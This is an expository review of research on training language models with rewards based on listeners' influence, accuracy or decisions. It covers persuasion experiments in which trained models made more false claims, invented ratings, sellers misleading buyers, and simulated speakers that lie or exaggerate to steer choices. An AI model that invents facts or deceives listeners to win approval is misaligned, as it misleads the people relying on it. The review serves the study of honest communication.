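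They measured false claims by having a stronger model compare each message with its source, such as the product description. They checked this method by hand, and it was right in 18 of 20 sampled cases for each type of false claim. The table shows the variant that also learned from comments. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, so 50% would mean no improvement.

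| Task and model | Win rate | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% of messages | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing in the paper's summary refers to the second row, and means roughly 27 misleading sales pitches out of 1,024 instead of 23. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where false claims almost tripled.

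The last row is a case of persuasion without loss of accuracy, since Llama's posts became more popular and less often false. Another case comes from a second set of experiments, where the simulated audience had only basic traits such as age and income instead of life stories. The trained models still won more votes in the election task, and false claims there did not increase on average. However, misleading sales pitches and populist language increased with both audiences.

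It is less clear that the reward caused the false claims. El and Zou compared each trained model with its untrained version, not with a model fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages. In the variant without comments, Qwen's sales pitches hardly became more popular, with a win rate of 50.1%, yet the share of misleading pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Some of the increase may therefore come from fine-tuning itself. However, El and Zou report that for most combinations of model and task, larger gains in popularity went with larger increases in harmful content.

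The simulated shoppers saw the pitches but not the product descriptions, so when a model invented a silicone case for a watch, they couldn't have known that the seller's description never mentioned silicone. El and Zou suggest that real customers might punish such inventions because they can draw on outside knowledge. In a test with people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. The gain in appeal carried over to people, but the test didn't measure how they react after discovering a false claim.

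### Political persuasion and factual accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of persuasion training. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with a language model instructed to move them towards a particular position, and rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers then had a model with web search check the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

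They tried two kinds of persuasion training. In one, they trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. In the other, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn, the speaker wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. This selects messages by their expected influence, as an influence reward would, but doesn't change the speaker's network. The table shows the effect of each method on two open Llama models, in percentage points.

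| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Picking the reply with the largest predicted effect | +2.32 | −2.22 |

Because the researchers randomly assigned people to the different versions, we can be fairly confident that selecting for influence caused the drop in accuracy. Instructions had a larger effect than the reward model. Telling models to rely on facts and evidence made them more persuasive, but the share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%.

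The number of checkable claims in a conversation was the best predictor of persuasion. The number of false claims added nothing once the researchers had accounted for the total, so falsehood itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people. Telling the largest Llama model to use invented information did not make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A more likely explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model gets more facts wrong when it is pushed to produce many of them. False claims became more common here but were apparently no more convincing than true ones, unlike the wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment, which became more convincing without becoming more common.

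When the researchers combined everything that raised persuasion, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them (about 7) were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Suppose a listener started at 50% on each claim and moved to 90%, like the listener in the left/right example. By my arithmetic, each claim from the most persuasive models would make this listener 0.09 bits less accurate on average, because only 70% of the claims are true and the listener breaks even at 73%. At the average error rate, each claim would make the listener 0.34 bits more accurate. Real listeners already know some of the facts and don't believe everything they hear, so this only illustrates how close the most persuasive models came to leaving people worse informed.

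Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, prompted models to persuade rather than training them to, so their study can't show the effect of a training reward. The models shifted people's attitudes by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, and raised about three times as much extra money for charity as professional canvassers did. When the researchers limited a model to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

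Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. With so few groups, the gap is weak evidence. A closer analysis suggests that accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded listeners about equally well. Listeners could hardly tell them apart, since the share of a speaker's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' feeling that the speaker had lied or made things up.

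Like the listeners in Jaques and colleagues' argument, these people were free to ignore useless messages, but they could hardly recognise false ones. The shift in their attitudes shrank from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points when the researchers asked again, usually about ten months later. But the effect of human persuaders also faded, from 7.3 points to 0.4, so this looks more like forgetting than learning to distrust a model.

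Some models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders did, and others were far less accurate. A model can therefore be persuasive and still be at least as accurate as human persuaders.

### Persuading people towards the truth

Hackenburg and colleagues cite other experiments in which chatbots talked people into or out of conspiracy beliefs. Models can evidently do both, so their effect on beliefs depends on the goal. If a designer rewards a model for lowering a person's belief in a false theory, the persuasion reward and the accuracy reward for that question are the same.

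It's harder to say whether persuasion improves people's knowledge more generally. The political experiments measured agreement with policies, which are not true or false, and the fact-checkers assessed what the models said, not what listeners came to believe. Hackenburg and colleagues think that dense, factual arguments could leave citizens better informed, depending on how accurate the claims are compared with what people would otherwise have heard and whether people can absorb so many of them.

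Even when the speaker is trying to convince the listener of something true, the reward can favour invented evidence, such as the guard in the treasure example. Listeners who can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones won't correct this.

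## What happens when language models are trained for listener accuracy?

People in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell a speaker's true claims from its false ones, so their reactions gave the speaker little reason to be accurate. A listener-accuracy reward doesn't depend on anyone spotting false claims. The most detailed test of this reward with language models is CoSIR (Collaboration via Surprisal-based Information Rewards), which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026.

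### A table that no agent sees in full

In each training task, a team of two to four agents looks for the best option in a larger version of the rating table described earlier, with four options and five attributes. Each agent gets a briefing with some of the 20 ratings. The agents message each other in ordinary English for three to eight rounds, without knowing how many rounds are left. At the end, each agent privately picks an option and adds up the ratings it knows.

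In 45% of the tasks, the ratings everyone starts with favour a wrong option, and the team can identify the best option from the ratings only if every private rating is revealed. A team that discusses only what everyone already knows is likely to agree on the wrong answer. Each listener also misses about 30% of the messages, so repeating a rating can still inform someone who missed it.

One language model plays every agent. At each turn it writes 16 possible messages, and the program scores all of them against the same conversation and sends one at random. The model can therefore learn that one message scored higher than another at the same point, which it couldn't learn from the team's final result.

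### What each message earns

The program scores a message by how much it lowers the *team surprisal*, which is the sum of all the agents' surprisals at the correct option. It computes each agent's surprisal with the exact Bayesian calculation described earlier.

Suppose only Agent 1 in a team of three knows that Option A has a good safety rating. The other two each give the correct option a probability of 1/4, and hearing the rating raises this to 1/2. Each teammate's surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1, so the total reduction is two bits. The program multiplies this by 0.7 to allow for lost messages and subtracts 0.01 for each rating stated, which leaves a reward of 1.39. If both teammates had already known the rating, the speaker would have lost 0.01.

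Chen and colleagues don't pay out this value in every case. The table applies their rules to single statements heard by two listeners.

| What the speaker states | Listeners' probability for the correct option | Reward (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A true rating from its briefing | 1/4 to 1/2 | 1.39 |
| A true rating from its briefing | 1/2 to 1/4 | −0.01 |
| An invented rating | 1/4 to 1/2 | −0.05 |
| An invented rating | 1/2 to 1/4 | −1.45 |
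| A teammate's false rating, passed on faithfully | Either way | −0.01 |

As the table shows, a lucky invention earns no positive reward, and the speaker loses only the usual 0.01 for a true rating that misleads for a while. The program deducts another 0.04 for each invention. The penalties for a single message total at most 2 bits, however badly it misleads the team.

Because the reward ignores temporary drops, it favours giving bad news first. Suppose a listener gives the correct option a probability of 1/2. A true poor rating lowers this to 1/4, and a true good rating in the next message brings it back to 1/2. Before the deductions, the speaker earns nothing for the poor rating and 1 bit for the good one, though the listener is no more accurate than at the start. If the good rating comes first, the probability rises to 3/4 and returns to 1/2, and the speaker earns only 0.58 bits. A speaker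 can't earn more by repeating ratings, because the program counts a rating only the first time a listener hears it.

Under the reward for questions described earlier, Agent 2 could earn up to two bits by asking for Option A's safety rating before Agent 1 shares it. The reward falls to 30% if the asker has already heard any report of that rating, and repeating a question that is still open earns nothing. An agent loses 0.1 for asking about something it already knows, and 0.1 for each turn it leaves a question open that it could answer. The untrained models rarely asked good questions, so Chen and colleagues added some example questions to the training data.

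Agents earn the last part of the reward for using what they hear. For each private answer, an agent earns the probability that its chosen option is best given its information, plus the fraction of the four totals it adds up correctly. An agent that picks an option with a 50% chance of being best and gets three totals right earns 1.25. The program doesn't check the choice against the true answer, so an agent loses no reward when the best-supported option turns out to be wrong.

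Like the positive listening loss, this reward encourages agents to respond to messages. The listening loss rewards any reaction, while this reward is highest for the reaction that the reports justify. However, the calculation treats every report as true, so an agent can earn the full reward for adding a teammate's invented rating to its total. This teaches listeners to trust reports, which should do little harm in a team where training also penalizes invented ones, but could make it easier for a speaker that gains from lying to exploit the model.

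### Results on tasks the models had not seen

Chen and colleagues trained three small models and tested them on seven other tasks that involve cooperation. They also trained copies of the models in the same games, rewarding them only for the team's final result. The table shows the largest model's (Qwen3-8B) score out of 100 on each task.

| Task | Before training | Outcome reward only | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
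| HiddenBench: choose an option by pooling private facts | 64.2 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| SILO-BENCH: compute a result from divided data | 63.5 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| SplitQA: combine two agents' paragraphs to answer a question | 57.5 | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| MathChat: solve maths problems in conversation | 78.5 | 79.6 | 82.5 |
| BenchForm: answer questions under pressure from peers | 49.8 | 51.8 | 53.1 |
| Einstein Puzzles: solve logic puzzles with split information | 3.6 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
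| Collaboration Tax: coordinate on a shared task | 35.5 | 35.0 | 38.8 |
| Sum | 352.6 | 363.7 | 384.4 |

Training with the outcome reward raised scores by an average of 1.6 points per task, and CoSIR raised them by 4.5. A third of CoSIR's gain comes from HiddenBench, the task most like the training games, and several of the other gains are no larger than the variation between the four test runs. The consistency of the results is better evidence than any single gain. Across the three models, CoSIR beat the untrained model in all 21 comparisons and beat outcome training in 19, with one tie and one loss. Summed over the tasks, Qwen3-4B scored 333.2 before training, 334.9 with the outcome reward and 357.9 with CoSIR. Gemma-3-4B scored 208.0, 211.1 and 235.9. The four runs appear to be repeated tests of one trained model, so they don't show how much the scores would change with retraining.

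CoSIR also differs from outcome training in two ways. It bases its rewards on the listeners' accuracy, and it scores each candidate message separately, whereas outcome training gives one score to a whole discussion. Some of CoSIR's advantage may come from scoring single messages, which an influence reward would also do.

BenchForm comes closest here to testing gullibility, because peers can push a model towards a wrong answer. CoSIR raised the three models' scores by 3.3, 1.5 and 0.6 points, so learning to use teammates' reports didn't make them worse at this. TalkHier, which has the model review and revise each message without extra training, did better on BenchForm with all three models, but its total score was lower than the untrained model's for the two smaller ones.

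### What changed in the conversations, and what didn't

In one HiddenBench task, the team has to choose a warehouse after a storm. Before training, one agent never mentioned that lightning had destroyed the generator at the most popular site, and another never mentioned that a different warehouse still had its full staff. All four agents chose a third site, which had lost half its roof. After training, the agents shared both facts in the first round and the team chose correctly. Chen and colleagues selected this case as an illustration, but average disclosure on HiddenBench also rose, though the two smaller models still withheld most of their private facts. The share of private facts disclosed rose from 68.5% to 74.3% for Qwen3-8B, from 24.5% to 33.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 9.9% to 15.3% for Gemma-3-4B.

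Chen and colleagues also had another language model label failures in conversations from three of the tasks. After training, the share of conversations in which agents ignored teammates' input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%, and the share in which they went ahead without needed clarification fell from 36.4% to 32.0%. Agents repeated steps in about 85% of conversations both before and after training, and the share in which they failed to recognise when to stop rose from 18.5% to 22.4%.

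Withholding information, the failure that the reward targets most directly, stayed at just under 19%. Agents disclosed more facts, but that measure counts specific facts that an agent stated at any time, while withholding is judged over a whole conversation across three tasks. The conversations contained 3.20 types of failure on average, down only slightly from 3.29.

Training took about 15 hours per model and changed scores on general tests of maths, knowledge and instruction-following by less than one point. The main limit, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the reward needs a toy world where the program knows every fact and can calculate what each one is worth. A team planning a research project has no such information. The approach therefore works only if the habits models learn in the toy world carry over to real tasks, and so far the evidence comes from three small models.

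### A seller trained not to mislead

In the house task that Abdulhai and colleagues reported in October 2025, the speaker has a reason to mislead, because the seller wants the buyer to come to a viewing. Let $\phi$ be the true features, $b_t$ the buyer's estimated beliefs after the seller's message number $t$, and $n$ the number of messages. The researchers compare belief misalignment with a measure that adds up every change in the buyer's beliefs, whether or not it brings the buyer closer to the truth:

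$$\text{belief change}=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\|b_t-b_{t-1}\|_1,\qquad \text{belief misalignment}=\frac1n\Big(\|\phi-b_n\|_1-\|\phi-b_0\|_1\Big).$$

Belief misalignment is negative if the buyer ends up closer to the truth. In one example from the study, the seller says nothing false, and the buyer starts out believing that the house has all five features.

| | Big | Garage | Quiet area | Basement | Backyard | Errors |
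|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | |
| Buyer at the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| After one update | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| After two updates | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| After three updates | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | 0 |

The buyer's beliefs change six times in three updates, so the belief change is 2, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 2.5 in this task. This high score makes the honest seller look deceptive. The misalignment is −0.67, which correctly shows that the buyer learned something. Two changes would have been enough to correct the buyer's mistakes. The other four come from the estimates for the quiet area and the backyard, which each flipped to the wrong answer and back. Those four changes raise the belief change but cancel out in the misalignment.

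Despite this, belief change agreed with people's ratings almost as well as misalignment did in the comparison described earlier. The two measures give different rankings only when speakers correct mistakes or estimates waver, so they are hard to tell apart in a sample with few honest corrections.

The researchers then trained Llama 3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on about 9,700 pairs of dialogues from the house task. They tried several combinations of reward and training algorithm and tested the resulting models on 2,400 other pairs.

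| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on a filtered set of dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained on the task reward alone (KTO algorithm) | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained on both task reward and misalignment (KTO) | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Trained to lower misalignment (REINFORCE algorithm) | 0.41 | 0.20 |
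| Trained to lower misalignment (PPO algorithm) | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The last row is the result mentioned earlier, with misalignment 77.6% lower than the instruction-tuned model's. Abdulhai and colleagues consider the loss of task reward insignificant, but it is a quarter of the instruction-tuned model's task reward. Their standard deviations, 0.21 and 0.26, measure variation between single conversations, not uncertainty in the averages. With this much variation, a gap of 0.13 would be statistically significant with about 26 independent conversations per model, so the loss is real if the averages come from anything like the 2,400 test dialogues.

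It is less clear that honesty caused the loss. Task reward also dropped to 0.40 for the model trained on it alone, so that training failed at its own goal, and the same problem may have affected the other runs. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues cut misalignment to 0.25 without lowering task reward. You would expect a fully honest seller to persuade fewer buyers, since some of them don't want the house as it really is. The table doesn't show how large that unavoidable loss is.

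The misalignment scores are also hard to interpret. The researchers rescale them to run from 0 to 1, and raw scores in the house task generally lie between −1 and 0.5. If the rescaling is linear over that range, a seller who leaves the buyer's beliefs unchanged scores 0.67. The scores of 0.42 and 0.49 would then mean that buyers were already ending up closer to the truth before training, and that training made a fairly informative seller more informative.

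The prompting results are another reason for caution. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's misalignment score in the house task was 0.68 without either instruction, 0.47 when the researchers told it to lie, and 0.75 when they told it to be honest. The researchers suggest that safety training may make the model resist an instruction to deceive, and that it may overcorrect when told to be truthful. It's also possible that the score reflects something besides deception, such as how the questioned model reacts to caveats.

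The seller's task may have been easier than it looks. According to the dataset description, the house's true features were the same in every conversation, although the example above uses a different house. If the seller always saw the same house in training, it could have lowered its score by memorizing five answers instead of learning to report the features given in its instructions.

### The missing rival

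Neither Chen and colleagues nor Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model on an influence reward, so their results can't show how much of the gain depends on comparing the listener's beliefs with the truth.

An influence reward would be easy to build with CoSIR, because the program already calculates the listeners' probabilities. In the two-option example from earlier, "A is good" makes a listener certain of A, so an influence reward on beliefs would be 1 bit whether or not the speaker invented the rating. Under CoSIR, a speaker with evidence for the rating gets 0.69 bits. If the speaker invented it and B is the better option, the reward is −8.6 bits, which the cap limits to −2.

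As long as speakers report only true ratings, though, the two rewards should be similar on average, because the average shift in belief equals the average gain in accuracy when the listener interprets the speaker correctly. The match would be only approximate here, because the calculation doesn't account for nearly half the tables being built to make a wrong option look good. Even so, an influence reward might have taught these cooperative agents to share facts almost as well, provided that something else discouraged them from inventing ratings. How much this condition matters depends on how often the models invent ratings. Chen and colleagues report measures of disclosure, replies and corrections, but not of false statements.

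In the house task, the closest comparison is the model trained only to persuade the buyer. Its misalignment was 0.44, about the same as the base model's 0.42. But training made it less persuasive, so this result doesn't show what a seller learns when it succeeds in influencing buyers.

### Text that tells the reader how sure to be

The idea of rewarding a text for what its reader comes to believe is older than either study. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied it to a different failure, in which a model that doesn't know an answer makes one up and states it with full confidence. A doctor who relies on a confident but wrong diagnosis will treat the wrong condition. If the text instead gives condition A a 60% chance and names the alternatives, the doctor can weigh the risks.

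They call a model *linguistically calibrated* if people who read its text end up with calibrated forecasts, meaning they are right about 60% of the time when they are 60% sure. They trained it in two steps. First, they had a seven-billion-parameter model write many answers to the same prompt, and had a stronger model summarise them, giving each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the answers named one band and 5% named another, the summary reported roughly those probabilities. They then fine-tuned the first model to write such summaries directly.

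The second step was training with the accuracy reward. The model wrote a paragraph about the topic of a trivia question without seeing the question. A stand-in reader then read the paragraph together with the question and gave probabilities for the possible answers. The model's reward was the log score of the correct answer, which discourages overconfidence. One network in the reader listed the answers the paragraph mentioned, and another estimated a probability for each. One penalty kept the probabilities adding up to 1, and another kept the model close to its starting point to stop it from drifting into text that exploited the reader's quirks.

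Band and colleagues compared this model with one rewarded only for whether its paragraph gave the correct answer. To test calibration, they grouped readers' forecasts by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with how often its forecasts were right. The model trained on the reader's log score had a much smaller gap and was at least as accurate. This held for people as well as simulated readers, even though no people took part in the training loop. The result is encouraging for the use of simulated readers, because Lazaridou and colleagues had found that less than half of their speakers' gains with a fixed listener carried over to people.

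However, the researchers told all readers, human and simulated, to ignore what they already knew about the answer. These readers were much like the trusting fixed listener in the left/right example, and readers with some knowledge and scepticism might respond differently. Many of the model's statements were also plain percentages, which are hard to misread. Band and colleagues say that ambiguous phrases, such as "I am fairly sure", need more study.

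A model could get a perfect calibration score by attaching its average accuracy to every claim, but readers couldn't then tell good answers from bad ones. The log score also rewards confidence levels that help readers tell them apart, and the trained model did use a wide range of them. It kept most of its calibration on science and medical questions, with simulated readers, and on biographies, which it had never trained to write. The reward taught it to report accurately how unsure it was but didn't fill the gaps in its knowledge. Its calibration was comparable to that of the much larger GPT-4, although it got far more facts wrong.

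### Rewarding the listener's answer

A simpler method rewards the speaker when the listener answers correctly, regardless of the listener's confidence. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025) used this reward to study how children might learn language from being understood. The speaker, a small model with 60 million parameters, summarised a passage. A frozen listener answered a question from the summary alone, and the speaker's reward was the overlap between this answer and the correct one.

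A pretrained speaker's reward rose during training, but its summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70%. Since the speaker didn't see the question, its safest summary left little out. The researchers then subtracted a length penalty from the reward. When the penalty's weight was large enough, the speaker dropped small words such as "the" and wrote in telegraphic fragments, and the listener's answers became worse. A penalty based on how improbable the text was under the listener's model caused much less of this. CoSIR's penalty of 0.01 bits per rating is far too small to have such an effect.

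The speaker's grammar did not improve under any setting. A speaker trained from scratch, alternating between ordinary text prediction and the game, failed in all four runs and ended up writing nonsense. A preliminary test suggests one reason. When the researchers removed all the function words from the original passages, the listener's answers became only slightly worse. A listener that understands broken English almost as well as correct English gives the speaker very little reason to improve, though Stöpler and colleagues interpret the result as some incentive to write grammatically. The training runs also lasted only 240 steps, so a longer run or a stricter listener might have given a different result.

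## Should the speaker be rewarded for the listener's beliefs or for the listener's decisions?

The speaker that Stöpler and colleagues trained did not know which question its listener would have to answer, so its safest summary left little out. A speaker that knows what the listener has to decide can include only the facts that bear on the decision. This suggests a third target, between influence and accurate beliefs, in which the speaker receives the same reward as the listener does for its choice. I call this a *decision reward*. Unlike an influence reward, it is high only when the listener chooses well. A more accurate belief increases it only if the belief leads to a better choice.

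*Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* gives the example of a friend who is about to step into a busy street. A remark about a passing cloud could teach the friend as much as a remark about an oncoming car, so a speaker rewarded only for the friend's beliefs would have no reason to mention the car instead of the cloud. "Cross after that car passes!" gets the friend across this street. "Look both ways!" also covers cars that the speaker can't see, and the friend can use it at the next street.

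### The rational speech act model

The paper builds on the rational speech act model, which cognitive scientists use to explain how people choose and interpret words. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) describes the model as a hierarchy of agents. A *literal listener* rules out every state in which the message is false and divides its belief among the rest in proportion to its prior beliefs. A *pragmatic speaker* chooses a message by predicting how the literal listener will interpret it. A *pragmatic listener* infers which states would have led such a speaker to send that message.

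The speaker sends message $u$ in state $w$ with probability

$$P(u\mid w)\propto\exp\{\beta\,U(u,w)\},\qquad U(u,w)=\log P_L(w\mid u),$$

where $P_L$ is the literal listener's belief and $\beta$ sets how reliably the speaker picks the best message. $U$ is the listener's log score, so the standard speaker behaves as if it earned a listener-accuracy reward.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, illustrate the model with the sentence "I ate some of the cookies". Suppose Alice is equally likely to have eaten none, a few or all of them. "Some" is literally true even if she ate them all, so a literal listener who hears it puts 50% on "a few" and 50% on "all". If Alice ate them all, saying "all" would make the listener 100% sure of the truth, compared with 50% for "some", so with $\beta=1$ she says "all" twice as often as "some". If she ate a few, only "some"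 is true. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore puts 75% on "a few". With a more careful speaker ($\beta=3$), the figure is 90%.

### Three speakers and nine objects

In most games in this field, the speaker does best with the same messages whether it is rewarded for the listener's beliefs or for the listener's decisions. In the left/right example, a listener that knows the state also knows where to go, so naming the true side is best under either reward. The 2021 paper first simulated a game of this kind, with one valuable object among three, and its three types of speaker all chose between the same two true messages.

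The researchers then designed a game called *signalling bandits*, after the "bandit" problems in which a player chooses among options with unknown payoffs. There are nine objects, each with a colour and a shape, and an object's value is the sum of the values of these two features. Green adds 2, blue subtracts 2 and a circle adds 1, so a green circle is worth 3. The listener sees three of the objects and picks one. The speaker knows all the values and sends one message about a single feature, such as "blue is worth −2", which may be false. The listener takes the message literally and usually picks the object it expects to be best.

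The speakers differ in what they try to increase:

- The *belief speaker* increases the log of the probability that the listener gives to the true values.
- The *action speaker* increases the log of the probability that the listener picks the single best object on offer.
- The *combined speaker* increases the listener's expected reward, $\sum_a \pi_L(a\mid u)\,R(a)$, where $\pi_L(a\mid u)$ is the probability that the listener picks object $a$ after message $u$, and $R(a)$ is the object's true value.

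The name of the last one is a little misleading, because it is the decision reward, with no separate reward for accurate beliefs. The results are averages over all 84 possible sets of three objects. In the last two rows of the table, the speaker chose its message as if the listener could pick from all nine objects.

| Speaker | True messages | Listener picks the best object | Reward from the choice at hand | Average reward over all sets of three |
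|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 49.9% | 0.539 | 0.539 |
| Action | 33.0% | 77.2% | 1.18 | 0.486 |
| Combined | 36.0% | 74.2% | 1.28 | 0.522 |
| Action, all nine objects | 44.0% | 56.6% | – | 0.748 |
| Combined, all nine objects | 53.4% | 62.7% | – | 0.949 |

The belief speaker always sent a random true message, because the listener started out equally unsure about every feature and so learned the same amount from any true message. The action speaker exaggerated whichever feature favoured the best object. This more than doubled the listener's reward from the current choice but left it with false beliefs, and over all sets of three the listener did slightly worse than with random true messages.

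The combined speaker also exaggerated, but it took the worst options into account. In one set, the best object was a red circle and another was a blue square. The action speaker got the listener to pick the red circle 73.7% of the time, for an average reward of 0.456. The combined speaker did so only 62.7% of the time but steered the listener away from the blue square, for a higher average reward of 0.482.

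Exaggeration appears to do little harm here, about 0.05 points, and none under another setting. The speakers in the table often send a second-best message, so some of their false statements are noise. When the researchers simulated speakers that always send a best message, those that considered only the current choice still lied about half the time. Even so, a false message that points to something useful can help the listener more in later choices than a random true one. The listener's average over all sets of three was 0.690 with the action speaker and 0.710 with the combined speaker, compared with 0.539 with the belief speaker.

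The best result came from the combined speaker that considered all nine objects and always sent its best message. It said "green is worth 2" every time, which is true, and the listener averaged 1.28. But 2 is an extreme value, and if the scale stops there, as it does in the group's later experiments, the speaker couldn't have exaggerated the value of green. By my arithmetic, a speaker that could say "green is worth 3" would, because the listener sometimes picks an object that looks worse, and a stronger claim makes this rarer. So the simulation shows that a wider range of choices makes a decision reward favour useful truths, but not that it removes every reason to exaggerate.

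### A lie that helps once

The later experiments replace the objects with mushrooms. In *Signaling Bandits*, a formal version of the model in the software library Linglib, green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2, while spots are worth 1, a plain cap 0 and stripes −1. Suppose the listener believes whatever it hears, expects every other feature to be worth 0, takes the mushroom it expects to be best and breaks ties at random.

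Today's patch has a plain green mushroom (worth 2), a striped green one (1) and a spotted red one (1). Tomorrow's has a plain blue one (−2), a striped green one (1) and a striped red one (−1). The guide speaks only once, today. The last column shows the average over all 84 possible patches. I calculated all the figures.

| What the guide says | Today | Tomorrow | Average patch |
|---|---|---|---|
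| Nothing | 1.33 | −0.67 | 0 |
| "Plain mushrooms are worth 2" (false) | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| "Take the plain green one" | 2 | −0.67 | 0.50 |
| "Green mushrooms are worth 2" (true) | 1.5 | 1 | 1.29 |
| "Spotted mushrooms are worth 1" (true) | 1 | −0.67 | 0.64 |

No true statement about a single feature leads the listener to as good a choice today as the lie does, because the best mushroom differs from the others in being plain, and plainness adds nothing to a mushroom's value. The next day, the listener still believes the lie and picks the plain blue mushroom, the worst in the patch.

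A listener-accuracy reward would rule out the lie, but it wouldn't lead the speaker to the most useful truth. If the listener thinks each feature is equally likely to be worth −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, a true message about any feature raises the probability of its real value from 20% to 100%. The speaker therefore earns 2.32 bits for "green is worth 2" and also for "red is worth 0", even though the second message doesn't help the listener choose. If the speaker picked one of the six true statements at random, the listener would earn 1.33 points today on average, the same as with no message.

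The instruction does as well as the lie today, without giving the listener a false belief. Some of the pressure to exaggerate in these simulations therefore arises because the speakers' vocabulary doesn't let them say "take that one".

In *How to talk so AI will learn*, the speaker's goal depends on its *horizon* $H$, the number of choices it expects the listener to make:

$$U=\frac1H\,U_{\text{present}}+\Big(1-\frac1H\Big)U_{\text{future}}.$$

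Here $U_{\text{present}}$ is the listener's expected reward in the patch that the speaker can see, and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the average of that reward over patches that nobody has seen yet. With $H=1$, the lie and the instruction tie at 2 points. With $H=2$, the totals are 2 points for the lie, 2.5 for the instruction and 2.79 for the truth about green. The paper's simulations show the same shift from instructions to descriptions as the horizon grows.

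### How people make the trade

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, tested people in a game where a message could be true and useless or false and useful. In Linglib's version of their model, the speaker's goal is

$$U=\lambda\,U_{\text{relevance}}+(1-\lambda)\,U_{\text{truth}}-\text{cost}.$$

The relevance term is higher for messages that improve the listener's choice. The truth term is 1 for a true message and −1 for a false one, so it works like Kartik's flat penalty for lying, not like a reward for listener accuracy. A speaker with $\lambda=1$ cares only about the listener's choice, and one with $\lambda=0$ cares only about telling the truth.

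In the first experiment, participants chose freely from 30 messages. In the second, they judged whether to endorse particular messages. The researchers biased some participants towards truth and others towards relevance. Linglib lists the weights $\lambda$ that best fitted each group.

| | Biased towards truth | Unbiased | Biased towards relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
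| Endorsement | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

No group was at 0 or 1. Sumers and colleagues conclude that people pursue both goals and trade them off gradually when they conflict.

Designers can't copy one of these weights directly into a reward, because the balance between truthfulness and relevance depends on the units. If relevance is the listener's expected points and messages cost nothing, the lie about plain mushrooms scores higher than the truth about green for a single choice when $\lambda$, the weight on relevance, is above 0.8. Only the groups biased towards relevance would favour the lie. If every mushroom were worth twice as many points, the threshold would fall to 0.67, and the unbiased group in the endorsement experiment would favour the lie too.

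People's reluctance to exaggerate also appeared in *How to talk so AI will learn*, where 99 participants acted as foraging guides and each advised 28 tourists. Each tourist was about to visit one patch that the guide could see and zero, one or three that the guide couldn't. Guides mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting only one patch and descriptions to the others. When describing, they regularly chose a true message such as "spots are worth 1" over an exaggeration that would have earned the tourist more. Unlike an agent trained on a decision reward, the guides never found out how their tourists did, so they couldn't learn that exaggerating worked better.

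### When the listener misjudges how far ahead the speaker is thinking

A pragmatic listener can learn more from a message than its literal meaning, but what it should infer depends on the speaker's horizon, the range of decisions the speaker is trying to inform. If a guide who cares only about this patch says "take the spotted red one", the listener learns that it is the best of the three in the patch. If the guide were teaching for many patches, the same words would be evidence that spots or red caps are good in general.

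Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, simulated a speaker with a horizon of 1 and listeners that assumed horizons from 1 to 10. Listeners that assumed too long a horizon read too much into the message and did worse in later patches than a listener that took the words literally. A listener that inferred the horizon along with the mushroom values avoided this error. An instruction suggests a short horizon, and a description suggests a longer one.

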